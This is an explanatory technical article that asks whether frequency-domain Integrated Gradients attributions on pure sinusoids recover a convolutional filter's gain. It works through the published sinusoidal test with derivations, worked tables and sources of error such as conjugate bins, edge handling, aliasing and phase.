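# Do attribution maps on sinusoidal inputs recover the frequency response of a convolutional filter?

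## What do an attribution map and a frequency response each measure?

An attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Together, these scores form an attribution map. The map has one score per pixel for a photograph, and usually one per moment for a recording of a voice or a pulse. Dozens of methods exist, and they often produce different maps for the same model and input.

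A filter turns one signal into another, and its frequency response describes how strongly it passes an oscillation of each frequency. Convolutional networks contain filters, and a filter's response can be calculated from its weights. It is therefore possible to feed a small network pure sinusoids, one frequency at a time, and compare the attribution maps with the response of its filter. *Time series saliency maps* (Kechris, Dan and Atienza, 2026) reports such a comparison, the sinusoidal test. The two quantities compared are different in kind, because a filter's frequency response is the same for every input, while an attribution map is specific to a model and one particular input.

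### Convolution and gain

A convolutional layer holds a short list of weights, the filter or kernel, and slides it along the signal. At each position it multiplies the samples under the filter by the weights and adds the products. If t counts the samples and the weights are w_0, w_1 and so on, the output is

y(t) = Σ w_n x(t − n).

The weights (1/2, 1/2) turn the samples 2, 4, 6 into 3 and 5, the averages of neighbouring samples. The weights (1/2, −1/2) turn the same samples into 1 and 1, half of each increase. When the input is an impulse, a single 1 among zeros, the output is the list of weights, so engineers also call that list the impulse response, as in the textbook page *The Running-Sum Lowpass Filter*. Deep-learning libraries usually skip the reversal of the weights that convolution strictly requires, but for real weights this doesn't change the gain, defined below.

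A sinusoid has the form x(t) = a cos(ωt + φ), with amplitude a, phase φ and frequency ω in radians per sample. The filter adds up delayed and rescaled copies of it, and any sum of sinusoids of one frequency is again a sinusoid of that frequency. The algebra is shortest with the complex exponential e^(jωt), where j is the square root of −1 and the real part is cos(ωt). Delaying it by n samples only multiplies it by e^(−jωn), so

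Σ w_n e^(jω(t − n)) = e^(jωt) × Σ w_n e^(−jωn) = H(ω) e^(jωt).

The factor H(ω) = Σ w_n e^(−jωn) is the frequency response. It is one complex number per frequency and does not depend on t. Its modulus b = |H(ω)| is the magnitude response, or gain, and its angle θ is the phase shift. The real input a cos(ωt + φ) therefore leaves the filter as a·b cos(ωt + φ + θ). Kechris and colleagues print the gain without the j in the exponent, but the j is necessary because without it the terms grow or decay instead of oscillating.

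A system has a frequency response in this sense only if it is linear and time-invariant. Linearity means that the response to a sum of signals is the sum of the responses, and time-invariance means that the system does not change over time. *Finding Frequency Response* explains that measuring a black box with sine waves tells an engineer little if it lacks these properties, because its output may not be a sinusoid. A network that applies a ReLU (the function that keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero) after its filter is not linear, so the network as a whole has no frequency response, although the filter inside it does.

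### Two running filters

The running example is a signal sampled 16 times a second for four seconds, for a total of 64 samples. A frequency of f Hz then corresponds to ω = 2πf/16.

The first filter is the two-tap average, with weights (1/2, 1/2). Serafin's *Introduction to digital filters* gives its response as H(ω) = ½(1 + e^(−jω)). To find the gain, Smith's *Amplitude Response* (2007) squares and adds the real and imaginary parts of the response of the undivided sum x(t) + x(t − 1), which gives (1 + cos ω)² + sin² ω = 2 + 2 cos ω = 4 cos²(ω/2). The square root is 2|cos(ω/2)|, and halving it gives |cos(ω/2)| for the average. The second filter is the two-tap difference, with weights (1/2, −1/2). Serafin leaves its response to the student, but the same steps with a minus sign give 2 − 2 cos ω = 4 sin²(ω/2), so its gain is |sin(ω/2)|.

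| Frequency | ω | Samples per cycle | Gain of the average | Gain of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | π/8 | 16 | 0.981 | 0.195 |
| 4 Hz | π/2 | 4 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 8 Hz | π | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average is a low-pass filter, which passes slow oscillations at almost full amplitude and removes fast ones. The difference is the matching high-pass filter. The middle row is easy to check by hand. A 4 Hz cosine has the repeating samples 1, 0, −1, 0, and averaging each sample with the one before it gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5. These are samples of a cosine with amplitude 0.707, delayed by an eighth of a cycle. No sample reaches 0.707 because the output peaks between samples.

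At 8 Hz, half the sampling rate, the amplitude of a sampled sinusoid depends on its phase. A cosine with phase zero has the samples 1, −1, 1, −1, but the same wave shifted by a quarter of a cycle is zero at every sample. A frequency sweep that includes 8 Hz therefore has to fix the phase too.

### Fourier bins

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a window of N samples as N complex coefficients, each standing for one frequency:

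z_k = (1/√N) Σ x(t) e^(−j2πkt/N).

The inverse transform reverses the sign of the exponent and sums over k to recover the samples exactly. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) uses this scaling, though its printed formula omits the sample number from the angle. Each coefficient corresponds to one frequency bin. In a four-second window, the bins are 0.25 Hz apart, so 1 Hz is bin 4, 4 Hz is bin 16 and 8 Hz is bin 32.

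For a real-valued signal, the coefficient in bin 64 − k is the complex conjugate of the one in bin k, so the bins above 32 add no information. A 1 Hz cosine of amplitude 1 therefore has two nonzero coefficients, each of magnitude 4, in bins 4 and 60. A 1.1 Hz cosine completes 4.4 cycles in the window and matches no bin, so its energy spreads over many bins, an effect called spectral leakage.

If the filter wraps around at the edge of the window, treating the last sample as the one before the first, it multiplies each bin's coefficient by the value of H at that bin's frequency and does not mix bins. The running example assumes this wraparound. Padding the edge with zeros instead would change one output sample in 64 there.

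### From gradients to Integrated Gradients

The gradient is the simplest attribution. It scores each input feature by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly, not how large the feature is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) illustrates this with the linear function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) for every input.

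People who debug linear models usually look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Gradient times input extends this to networks by scoring feature i as x_i × ∂f/∂x_i. This score uses the slope only at the input itself, which can mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though x is responsible for the whole output.

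Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), needs a baseline: a reference input x′ that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image or, for the filters here, the all-zero signal. The method follows the straight line from baseline to input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

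In the flat example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the change in output.

IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. As α grows, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each feature's slope times its speed. Integrating that rate gives the total change in the output, and the integral splits into one term per feature, which is that feature's IG score. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

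Two simple functions, both evaluated at the input (2, 3), show the differences. The first is the two-tap average of the two numbers, and the second is their product.

| Method | Average, output 2.5 | Product, output 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 2) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1.5) | (6, 6) |
| IG, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (3, 3) |
| IG, baseline (2, 0) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 6) |

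For the average, gradient times input and zero-baseline IG agree because the slope is the same everywhere. They differ for the product, where gradient times input assigns a total of 12 units of credit for an output of 6. In the last row, the baseline already contains the 2, so the whole change in output comes from moving the second number from 0 to 3. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the product at the input (1, 1) and regard both IG answers as valid because the two baselines define different comparisons.

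Gradient times input is complete for any model in which multiplying the input by any nonnegative number multiplies the output by the same number. The same survey lists it as complete only for linear models, which is too narrow. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) is not linear, but at (1, 3) its gradient is (1, 0), gradient times input is (1, 0), and the scores sum to the output of 1. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier work that gradient times input equals IG with a zero baseline for models that meet the wider condition.

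An IG score is in units of the model's output. For a model of this kind, doubling the amplitude of a sinusoid doubles every score but leaves the filter's gain unchanged. Each map also covers only one input, whereas a gain curve covers all frequencies. Comparing the two therefore requires a fixed amplitude, one map per frequency, and a choice of which number to take from each map.

### Why attributions are hard to check

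Nobody knows the right attribution map for a large network. Completeness does not determine one, because for the 64-sample window it is a single equation with 64 unknowns, which infinitely many maps satisfy. Attribution methods add different assumptions, so they produce different maps. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

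Attribution maps are hard to test by experiment. A common test deletes the highest-scoring features and checks whether the output drops. But the output may drop only because the altered input is unlike anything the network saw in training. Sundararajan and colleagues could think of no empirical evaluation that separated errors caused by altering the data from errors in the model or in the attribution method, so they relied on axioms such as completeness instead. Other researchers kept proposing measures. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that counted more than 400 of them, and say they are unreliable largely because they lack an outside reference.

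A small model with known weights supplies part of that reference. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) build networks by hand so that each performs one simple operation, and use them like unit tests. Because the workings of each network are known, wrong scores cannot be the model's fault. Synthetic data with a trained network gives weaker assurance, because what the network relies on has to be inferred. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes networks trained to recognise geometric shapes on busy backgrounds. They reach about 99% accuracy, from which the paper reasonably infers that they rely on the shapes.

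Knowing a model's weights does not always settle which attribution is correct. The product function is fully known, yet it has two defensible attributions at the same input. The reference used to check an attribution may also describe either the data or the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model. A filter's gain describes only the model.

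For these reasons, researchers often settle for a sanity check, a test that any adequate method should pass. Failing one is strong evidence against a method. The best-known example, from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaces a network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. Sarpong and Commey call such checks necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be useless.

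### Why time points explain oscillations poorly

A single sample of an oscillation doesn't belong to a recognisable object, as a pixel in an image often does. Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that identifies the frequency of one sinusoid. No individual crest or trough matters to the answer, because the spacing between them determines the frequency.

An example worked from the definitions uses a network that applies one of the two running filters, average or difference, then a ReLU, and then averages the result over the window (average pooling). The input is the 4 Hz cosine with samples 1, 0, −1, 0. Both filters have a gain of 0.707 at 4 Hz, and the network outputs 0.25 with either one. Zero-baseline IG over time points gives a score of zero to every sample that is itself zero, which is half of them, however the network uses the neighbouring samples. The crests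 receive the entire 0.25 with the average filter, while crests and troughs share it equally with the difference filter. The two networks therefore have the same gain and output but different time maps, and neither map gives a frequency. Shifting the wave by one sample also shifts both maps by one sample.

In real recordings, signals also overlap. Kechris and colleagues study a network that estimates heart rate from an optical sensor on the wrist, where the pulse mixes with interference from movement. Each sample is the sum of pulse and interference, unlike a pixel in a photograph, which shows only the nearer object when one hides another. We therefore can't tell from a high score on a sample which of the two the network used.

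They also measured the difference by deletion. Removing the top 3% of frequency bins, ranked by their method, changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average. Removing the top 3% of time points changed it by 10, only slightly more than the 8.5 from removing bins at random. When they removed half of all features, the changes were closer, at 127 and 105 respectively. Part of the difference arises because a steady pulse fills a handful of frequency bins but hundreds of time samples, so deleting a few bins can erase it while deleting a few samples cannot. The results are therefore stronger evidence that frequency describes this signal compactly than they are evidence about the quality of the attribution scores.

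Frequency-domain IG makes the corresponding change of units. It places the inverse Fourier transform in front of the unchanged network, so that the Fourier coefficients become the input, and runs Integrated Gradients on them. Each coefficient has a real and an imaginary part, and a bin's score is the sum of their scores. Completeness still holds because the combined function produces the same output for the same signal. However, the user has to choose the domain, and Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce maps that look clean but mislead.

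## How is the sinusoidal test run, and what did the published version show?

Kechris and colleagues published the sinusoidal test in May 2025, in the paper that introduced their version of frequency-domain IG. They revised the paper in May 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it that year. In the abstract of the conference version, they list "controlled mechanistic experiments" among their evidence. These are experiments on a network whose workings they know because they built it.

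### The test network

The network has one convolutional layer with two filters, then a ReLU, then average pooling. Each filter has its own output, or channel, which is a single number:

f(x) = mean over t of ReLU(y(t)),

where y is the filtered signal. The formula has no bias, the constant that convolutional layers often add before the ReLU, so the all-zero signal gives an output of zero.

The network classifies sinusoids as slow or fast. Kechris and colleagues draw the slow and fast frequencies from normal distributions centred on 1 Hz and 4 Hz, both with a spread of 0.5. They built one low-pass and one high-pass filter by hand instead of training them, both with a cutoff at 2.5 Hz, three spreads from each centre. If the spread is a standard deviation, only about one sinusoid in 740 falls on the wrong side of the cutoff. A slow sinusoid passes through the low-pass filter and almost vanishes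 in the high-pass one, while a fast sinusoid does the opposite, so the larger output identifies the class.

The two-tap average and difference from the running example would do this job badly. Their gains are equal at 4 Hz, in the middle of the fast class, so both channels would return about the same number there.

For one sinusoid from each class, the paper shows IG maps over time and over frequency. The time maps highlight points at regular intervals, and it is hard to tell from them why the network classified each input as it did. In the frequency maps, the slow example has a score only at its 1 Hz component and the fast example only at its 4 Hz component.

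### Integrated Gradients on complex coefficients

Frequency-domain IG needs a gradient with respect to complex numbers, but the ordinary complex derivative doesn't provide one for a network whose output is real. That derivative exists only if the slope is the same in every direction of the complex plane, and a real-valued function meets this condition only where it is constant. Kechris and colleagues therefore treat each Fourier coefficient z_k = p_k + jq_k as two real inputs, p_k and q_k.

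Let g(z) be the network's output on the signal that the inverse Fourier transform builds from the coefficients z, and let ẑ = p̂ + jq̂ be the coefficients of the baseline. The score of bin k is the sum of the ordinary IG scores of p_k and q_k:

IG_k(z) = ∫₀¹ [ ∂g/∂p_k × (p_k − p̂_k) + ∂g/∂q_k × (q_k − q̂_k) ] dα.

The paper also gives a shorter form. It uses the complex partial derivative ∂g/∂z_k = ½(∂g/∂p_k − j ∂g/∂q_k), which exists for functions like g even though the ordinary derivative does not:

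IG_k(z) = 2 ∫₀¹ Re{ ∂g/∂z_k × (z_k − ẑ_k) } dα.

The two forms are equal. Because −j times j is 1, the real part of the product in the braces is half the sum in the longer form, and multiplying by the factor 2 gives the full sum.

The scores of a coefficient's real and imaginary parts add up to the score of its frequency bin. For example, if g(z) = |z|, the input is z = 3 + 4j and the baseline is zero, the slope is 0.6 in the real direction and 0.8 in the imaginary direction all along the path. The real part therefore scores 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 and the imaginary part scores 4 × 0.8 = 3.2, so the bin scores 5, which equals the output. Shifting a wave in time rotates its coefficient. After a rotation to z = 5, the real part would score 5 and the imaginary part 0, but the bin's total would not change, which is a good reason to report only the total.

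Kechris and colleagues compute the integral as follows:

1. Transform the input and the baseline into Fourier coefficients, and choose a number of steps n.
2. For each i from 1 to n, form the point that lies a fraction i/n of the way from the baseline coefficients to the input coefficients.
3. Transform that point back into a signal and run the network on it.
4. Use the library's automatic differentiation to get the slopes with respect to the real and imaginary parts, and add them to two running totals.
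5. Divide both totals by n, multiply them by the real and imaginary distances travelled, and add the two products for each bin.

The printed listing uses the same symbol for the moving point and the baseline, so a programmer who copied it literally would overwrite the baseline on the first pass. A second listing uses the shorter formula and has to reverse the sign of the imaginary part of each gradient, because PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two supported deep-learning libraries, return the complex conjugate of the derivative. A programmer who forgets this step may not notice on a cosine of phase zero, whose coefficients have no imaginary part, but with a phase of an eighth of a cycle the scores no longer add up to the output.

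Any number of steps, even one, gives the exact integral for this network, because doubling the input doubles the output and every slope stays the same along the path. The listing starts at i = 1, which avoids the all-zero signal at i = 0, where every ReLU is at its kink and its slope is undefined.

### From the filtered amplitude to the attribution

The central result predicts what this procedure returns for a pure sinusoid. Suppose the input is a cos(ωt + φ), with a positive amplitude a and a whole number of cycles in the window. The filter turns it into a wave of amplitude ab, where b is the gain at that frequency. The ReLU keeps the positive half of each cycle and sets the rest to zero, and average pooling takes the mean. If u is the angle of the filtered wave, the positive half runs from u = −π/2 to u = π/2, so the mean over a full cycle is

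(1/2π) ∫ ab cos u du = (ab/2π) × [sin(π/2) − sin(−π/2)] = ab/π.

The output is thus about 0.318 times the filtered amplitude. The phase does not affect it, because shifting a continuous wave does not change its mean over whole cycles.

This step comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *DC is all you need* (Kechris, Dan and colleagues, 2024), which writes the ReLU as ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2. Over whole cycles, y averages to zero and |y| averages to 2/π times the amplitude, so the ReLU's output averages to 1/π times the amplitude. The ReLU therefore creates a constant part, called the DC (direct current) component, from an oscillation that had none, and average pooling extracts it. For a sinusoid of amplitude 1, the paper gives the result as b/π.

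In the same work, Kechris and colleagues used this property to classify sinusoids almost without training. Their three classes had frequencies near 3, 5 and 10 Hz, and the network had a single two-tap filter with random weights, followed by a ReLU and average pooling. Its output differed between the classes, and a plot of output against frequency showed the separation. The algebra explains why random weights suffice. A filter with weights w₀ and w₁ has the gain

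b = √(w₀² + w₁² + 2w₀w₁ cos ω),

and cos ω falls steadily between zero frequency and half the sampling rate. Unless one of the weights is zero, the gain therefore either rises or falls over the whole range, and no two frequencies share the same output.

The attribution method uses the all-zero signal as the baseline, so every baseline coefficient is zero. A pure sinusoid that matches a bin also has zero coefficients at all other frequencies. Those coefficients don't change between the baseline and the input, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. By completeness, all scores sum to f(x) − f(0) = ab/π, so the score at the probed frequency must be ab/π. Multiplying that score by π/a gives the gain b. Completeness and the zeros at absent frequencies therefore guarantee part of the agreement between the scores and the filter's frequency response.

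### How the two conjugate bins share the total

Kechris and colleagues assign ab/π to a single coefficient, but the full Fourier transform of a real sinusoid has two nonzero coefficients, in bins k and N − k. By the definition of the transform, these coefficients have equal real parts and opposite imaginary parts, and so do the slopes with respect to them. The sign changes cancel when each coefficient is multiplied by its slope, so each bin receives half of the total, ab/2π. For the two-tap average and a 1 Hz cosine of amplitude 1, the predicted total is 0.981/π = 0.312, so bins 4 and 60 should receive 0.156 each. Reading only bin 4 would therefore give half the filter's true gain.

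A one-sided transform avoids the problem by keeping only bins 0 to 32 and rebuilding the others from them. In the example, bin 4 then receives the whole 0.312. The separate *freqIG* package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, uses a one-sided transform.

The score can also be written out for the Fourier transform, which makes the role of the conjugate bin visible. Let r_k and ψ_k be the magnitude and angle of the coefficient in bin k, and let ḡ(t) be the average gradient at sample t along the path. For a zero baseline and the full transform,

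IG_k = (r_k/√N) Σ ḡ(t) cos(2πkt/N + ψ_k).

The score is large and positive when the gradient oscillates in step with that component of the signal, and negative when the two are half a cycle apart. Kechris and colleagues derive a version with an extra factor of 2, which is correct if the score for each bin up to the middle of the spectrum also includes its conjugate's score. Applying the factor to all 64 bins would make the scores add up to twice the network's output.

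Their gain formula also needs two corrections. The exponent combines a frequency in hertz with a sample number, so it must be divided by the sampling rate. It is also missing the imaginary unit j, without which the two-tap average would have a gain of 0.52 at 8 Hz instead of zero. Kechris and colleagues include j in the formula in *DC is all you need*, so the omission looks like a typing error and doesn't affect the derivation.

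### What the published plot shows

Kechris and colleagues feed the network cosines of amplitude 1 at a series of frequencies, run frequency-domain IG on each, and "aggregate all produced IGs". They plot the result in black over the two filters' response curves, which are in blue and orange. The plot appears next to the derivation of ab/π in an earlier version of the paper, but the revised version moves it to an appendix.

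The plot is the only result they report for the test. They give no measure of the distance between the attributions and the curves, such as a mean error or a correlation, and they run no other attribution method on the same sinusoids. Their numerical comparisons with rival methods use recordings of spoken digits instead. The plot therefore supports only the conclusion that their program behaves as their derivation predicts on two filters they designed. A reader cannot tell from it how large the remaining errors are, or whether a cruder method would have produced the same picture.

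The word "aggregate" is also ambiguous about how a series of maps becomes one curve. The experimenter could take the score at the probed frequency from each map, sum all the scores in each map and plot the total at the probed frequency, or add the maps together bin by bin. If every sinusoid matches a bin and the experimenter probes each bin once, all three methods give the same curve, apart from the factor of 2 for conjugate bins. They give different curves when a sinusoid falls between bins, because its attribution spreads over several of them. Comparing the result with the response curve also requires rescaling, since the predicted score is b/π and the response curve shows b.

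The PyPI page for *cross domain saliency maps*, the authors' own library, gives no rule for combining maps from several inputs. The library returns one score per frequency component for one input and one output channel. The paper links to separate code for reproducing its results, which is where to look for the exact rule. Anyone who repeats the test should state the rule they use, and the sum over each map is the easiest to defend because completeness fixes its value.

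### Whole cycles and edge effects

The derivation assumes a continuous wave and whole cycles, but a real run has a finite number of samples. The resulting errors can be large enough to make a correct attribution method look wrong, so an experimenter has to control them before blaming the method. The figures in the rest of this section are calculated from the definitions for the 64-sample window at 16 samples a second.

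A sinusoid whose frequency matches no bin causes two separate errors. The 1.1 Hz cosine, for example, completes 4.4 cycles in the window. Counting conjugates, a little over half of its energy falls in bin 4 (1 Hz), about a quarter falls in bin 5 (1.25 Hz), and the rest spreads further out. With a smooth filter, the attribution follows the energy closely, because the network's slopes switch on and off in time with the filtered wave and each component's attribution is therefore roughly proportional to its power in that wave. Reading only the nearest bin would recover a little over half of the correct score. For a sinusoid halfway between two bins, the share would drop to about 40%.

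The total also changes. The extra 0.4 of a cycle may be mostly crest or mostly trough, depending on where the wave starts, so the mean after the ReLU can be anywhere from 0.289 to 0.358 times the filtered amplitude, instead of 0.318. Summing the scores over the whole map corrects the spreading but not this error, because the scores add up to the network's actual output.

Probing only at the bin frequencies, which are the multiples of 0.25 Hz in the running example, removes both errors. A longer window gives a finer grid. For example, an eight-second window has bins 0.125 Hz apart.

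The edges of the window matter more for long filters than for short ones. Zero padding affects only one output sample of a two-tap filter, but a filter with 33 taps, a plausible length for a sharp cutoff, would compute 32 of its 64 output samples from incomplete data. Leaving out the padding removes those samples but shortens the output to 32 samples, or two seconds. A 1.25 Hz sinusoid completes five cycles in the input but only two and a half in the shorter output. The mean after the ReLU then ranges from about 0.255 to 0.382 times the filtered amplitude, an error of up to 20% in either direction, even though the input matches a bin exactly.

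Wrapping the signal around at the edge solves this for sinusoids that match a bin, because the last sample then leads smoothly into the first. If the network must handle edges differently, the experimenter can choose frequencies that complete whole cycles in both the input and the shortened output. In the example with 33 taps, the multiples of 0.5 Hz do this. The zeros at absent frequencies depend only on the input and the baseline, so they remain under any edge handling. An attribution map can therefore show a single peak in the right place but at the wrong height.

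### Phase and sampling errors

Even with whole cycles and wraparound, the output can depend on the phase. For example, the two-tap average has a gain of 0.707 at 4 Hz, so the predicted output is 0.707/π = 0.225. The filter turns a cosine of phase zero into 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, so the mean after the ReLU is 0.250. If the cosine starts an eighth of a cycle further along, the filtered samples are 0.707, 0, −0.707, 0, and the mean is 0.707/4 = 0.177. Other phases give values in between.

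Frequency-domain IG reproduces these numbers. At 4 Hz, the attributions of the two conjugate bins sum to 0.250 for one phase and 0.177 for the other. Multiplying by π gives estimated gains of 0.785 and 0.555, against a true gain of 0.707. The first estimate is 11% too high and the second is 21% too low, although the attributions are exact and add up to the output in both cases.

The cause is aliasing, in which sampling too few points per cycle makes a fast oscillation look like a slower one. Here there are only four samples per cycle of the original wave. The ReLU cuts off the troughs, which adds new oscillations at even multiples of the original frequency. For a 4 Hz wave, the fourth multiple is 16 Hz, which equals the sampling rate. An oscillation at the sampling rate has the same value at every sample, so it looks like a constant and raises or lowers the mean, depending on the phase. In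 a simulation for *DC is all you need*, Kechris and colleagues sampled sinusoids of 5 to 20 Hz at 1,024 Hz to avoid aliasing after the ReLU, which gave even the fastest about 51 samples per cycle.

Many samples per cycle are sufficient but not always necessary, because the result depends on how many different points of the wave are sampled over the whole window. At 4 Hz, the samples fall on the same four points in every cycle, but at 4.25 Hz the points shift slightly from one cycle to the next, so 64 samples fall on 64 different points. In general, a sinusoid in bin k of an N-sample window is sampled at N / gcd(k, N) different points. The table gives the results for the two-tap average and a sinusoid of amplitude 1.

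| Frequency | Bin | Different points reached | Gain b | Predicted output b/π | Actual output, lowest to highest over all phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 4 | 16 | 0.981 | 0.312 | 0.308 to 0.314 |
| 2 Hz | 8 | 8 | 0.924 | 0.294 | 0.279 to 0.302 |
| 3.75 Hz | 15 | 64 | 0.741 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 4 Hz | 16 | 4 | 0.707 | 0.225 | 0.177 to 0.250 |
| 4.25 Hz | 17 | 64 | 0.672 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
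| 6 Hz | 24 | 8 | 0.383 | 0.122 | 0.115 to 0.125 |

Moving the probe by a single bin, from 4 Hz to 4.25 Hz, reduces the largest possible error from 21% to less than 0.1%. Whole numbers of hertz look like the natural choice for a sweep, but in this window they are among the worst. For an even number M of different points, the output lies between

(ab/M) × cot(π/M) and (ab/M) × 1/sin(π/M).

The shortfall is the larger of the two errors, at roughly 3.3/M² of the prediction. Keeping it below 1% requires about 19 points. A window whose length is a prime number of samples would reach every point at every bin frequency above zero, and so avoid the problem without a higher sampling rate.

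An experimenter who cannot change the window can average over phases instead. If the starting phase is uniformly distributed over the cycle, so is the angle of the filtered wave at each sample, and the expected value of each sample after the ReLU is exactly ab/π. At 4 Hz, the average over all phases is therefore 0.225, as predicted. Averaging only two phases, with values of 0.250 and 0.177, gives 0.213, which is still 5% too low. Sixteen evenly spaced phases over a full cycle produce only four distinct sets of sampled points, because a quarter-cycle shift just reorders the points. Any four consecutive phases therefore provide the same information as all sixteen, and they reduce the error at 4 Hz to about 1%.

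## What happens if the model is strictly linear?

The network that Kechris and colleagues test is nonlinear because it has a ReLU between its filtering and averaging steps, which are both linear. If a linear model outputs c for a signal, it outputs −c for the same signal turned upside down. Turning a sinusoid upside down only shifts it by half a cycle, and the test network outputs ab/π for every phase, so it gives the same positive output for both signals.

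### Average pooling without a ReLU

Suppose an experimenter deletes the ReLU and keeps everything else. Kechris and colleagues do not report this variant, but the definitions settle the outcome. With wraparound, delaying a signal does not change its mean, so the output is

mean over t of Σ w_n x(t − n) = (Σ w_n) × mean of x = H(0) × mean of x.

H(0) is the filter's response at zero frequency, which is 1 for the two-tap average and 0 for the two-tap difference. A sinusoid with a whole number of cycles has a mean of zero, so the output is zero at every probed frequency, whatever the filter. The low-pass and high-pass channels of the published classifier would both give zero, so the network could no longer distinguish slow waves from fast ones.

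Frequency-domain IG gives the same flat result. Only bin 0 affects the output, and the sinusoid has no energy there, so all 64 scores are zero. In the time domain, IG gives each sample a score equal to its value times H(0)/64. With the average filter, the time map is therefore a scaled-down copy of the input, and its scores sum to zero.

Padding the edge with zeros produces a small output unrelated to the gain. For a cosine of amplitude 1 and phase zero, the output is −cos(ω)/128 with the average filter and +cos(ω)/128 with the difference filter. Its magnitude never exceeds 0.008, compared with 0.312 for the average filter at 1 Hz with the ReLU. But an experimenter who rescales every curve to a maximum of 1 might mistake the resulting smooth curve for a frequency response.

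The model therefore needs the ReLU or another function that turns an oscillation's amplitude into a mean. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value would double the output to 2ab/π, and squaring would give a²b²/2. The hyperbolic tangent, another common activation function, would not work, because its outputs for crests and troughs cancel over a whole cycle, giving a mean of zero.

In *DC is all you need*, Kechris and colleagues also trained three networks on their 3, 5 and 10 Hz classes. One had ReLUs in its two convolutional layers. The other two did not, and one of those received inputs with an added constant. Over 100 repetitions of the training, they found that the network without convolutional ReLUs learned more easily with the constant. However, the constant was 1, 2 or 3 depending on the class, so it was enough to identify the class by itself. All three networks also ended in a nonlinear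 classifier, so none was strictly linear.

### A model that outputs one filtered sample

A linear model can respond to sinusoids if it outputs a single filtered sample instead of an average. Let the model be f(x) = y(t₀), where t₀ is a fixed position in the window. For the input a cos(ωt + φ), its output is

f(x) = ab cos ψ, with ψ = ωt₀ + φ + θ,

where θ is the filter's phase shift and ψ is the phase of the filtered wave at the chosen sample. With the all-zero baseline and a sinusoid that matches a bin, the earlier argument from completeness still applies, so the probed frequency receives the whole output, ab cos ψ.

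The score also follows directly from the weights. In Fourier coordinates, the model multiplies each coefficient by a fixed complex number and adds up the real parts:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ Re{ H(ω_k) e^(jω_k t₀) z_k }.

Each term of this sum is the IG score of one bin, because a linear model's slope is constant along the path. The sinusoid's coefficient in bin k is (a√N/2) e^(jφ), so the score of bin k is (ab/2) cos ψ. The conjugate bin has the same score, and the two sum to ab cos ψ.

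The score is thus signed and depends on the wave's phase at the chosen sample. For a 4 Hz wave with amplitude 1 and t₀ = 0, the two-tap average filter averages the samples cos φ and cos(φ − π/2), so its output is ½(cos φ + sin φ) = 0.707 cos(φ − π/4). The two-tap difference gives ½(cos φ − sin φ) = 0.707 cos(φ + π/4).

| Starting phase, in cycles | Score with the average | Score with the difference |
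|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1/8 | 0.707 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3/8 | 0 | −0.707 |

Adding half a cycle to the input's phase reverses the sign of every score. Both filters have a gain of 0.707 at 4 Hz, yet at a phase of 1/8 cycle the difference filter scores zero and the other scores 0.707. Each score is a correct attribution for its output, but an experimenter who used only that phase would conclude that the difference filter blocks 4 Hz.

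Fixing the phase at zero for a whole sweep is no safer. The score at t₀ = 0 is then b cos θ, which for the two-tap average equals cos²(ω/2), the square of the gain. The curve falls smoothly from 1 to 0, as a low-pass response should, but at 6 Hz it is 0.146, while the gain is 0.383. If the model outputs the middle sample of the window (t₀ = 32), the score also changes sign from each bin to the next. A sweep in whole hertz would miss these sign changes, because those frequencies all fall in even-numbered bins.

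### Turning signed scores into a gain

An experimenter can remove the dependence on phase by running each frequency at several phases and combining the scores. A plain average fails, since cos ψ averages to zero over a full cycle. Two other rules work:

mean of |ab cos ψ| = 2ab/π, and root mean square of ab cos ψ = ab/√2.

For the two-tap average at 4 Hz, these are 0.450 and 0.5. Multiplying the first by π/2 or the second by √2 recovers the gain of 0.707.

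The first rule is closely related to the published network. Moving the chosen sample along the window has the same effect as changing the phase, so averaging absolute scores over all phases is like averaging |y(t)| over all positions. The published network gives ab/π instead of 2ab/π because its ReLU keeps only the positive half of the wave. That ReLU is the nonlinear step in the published test, but with a linear model the experimenter supplies this step when combining the maps. The definition of "aggregate" therefore matters much more, because adding up the signed maps would give zero for every filter.

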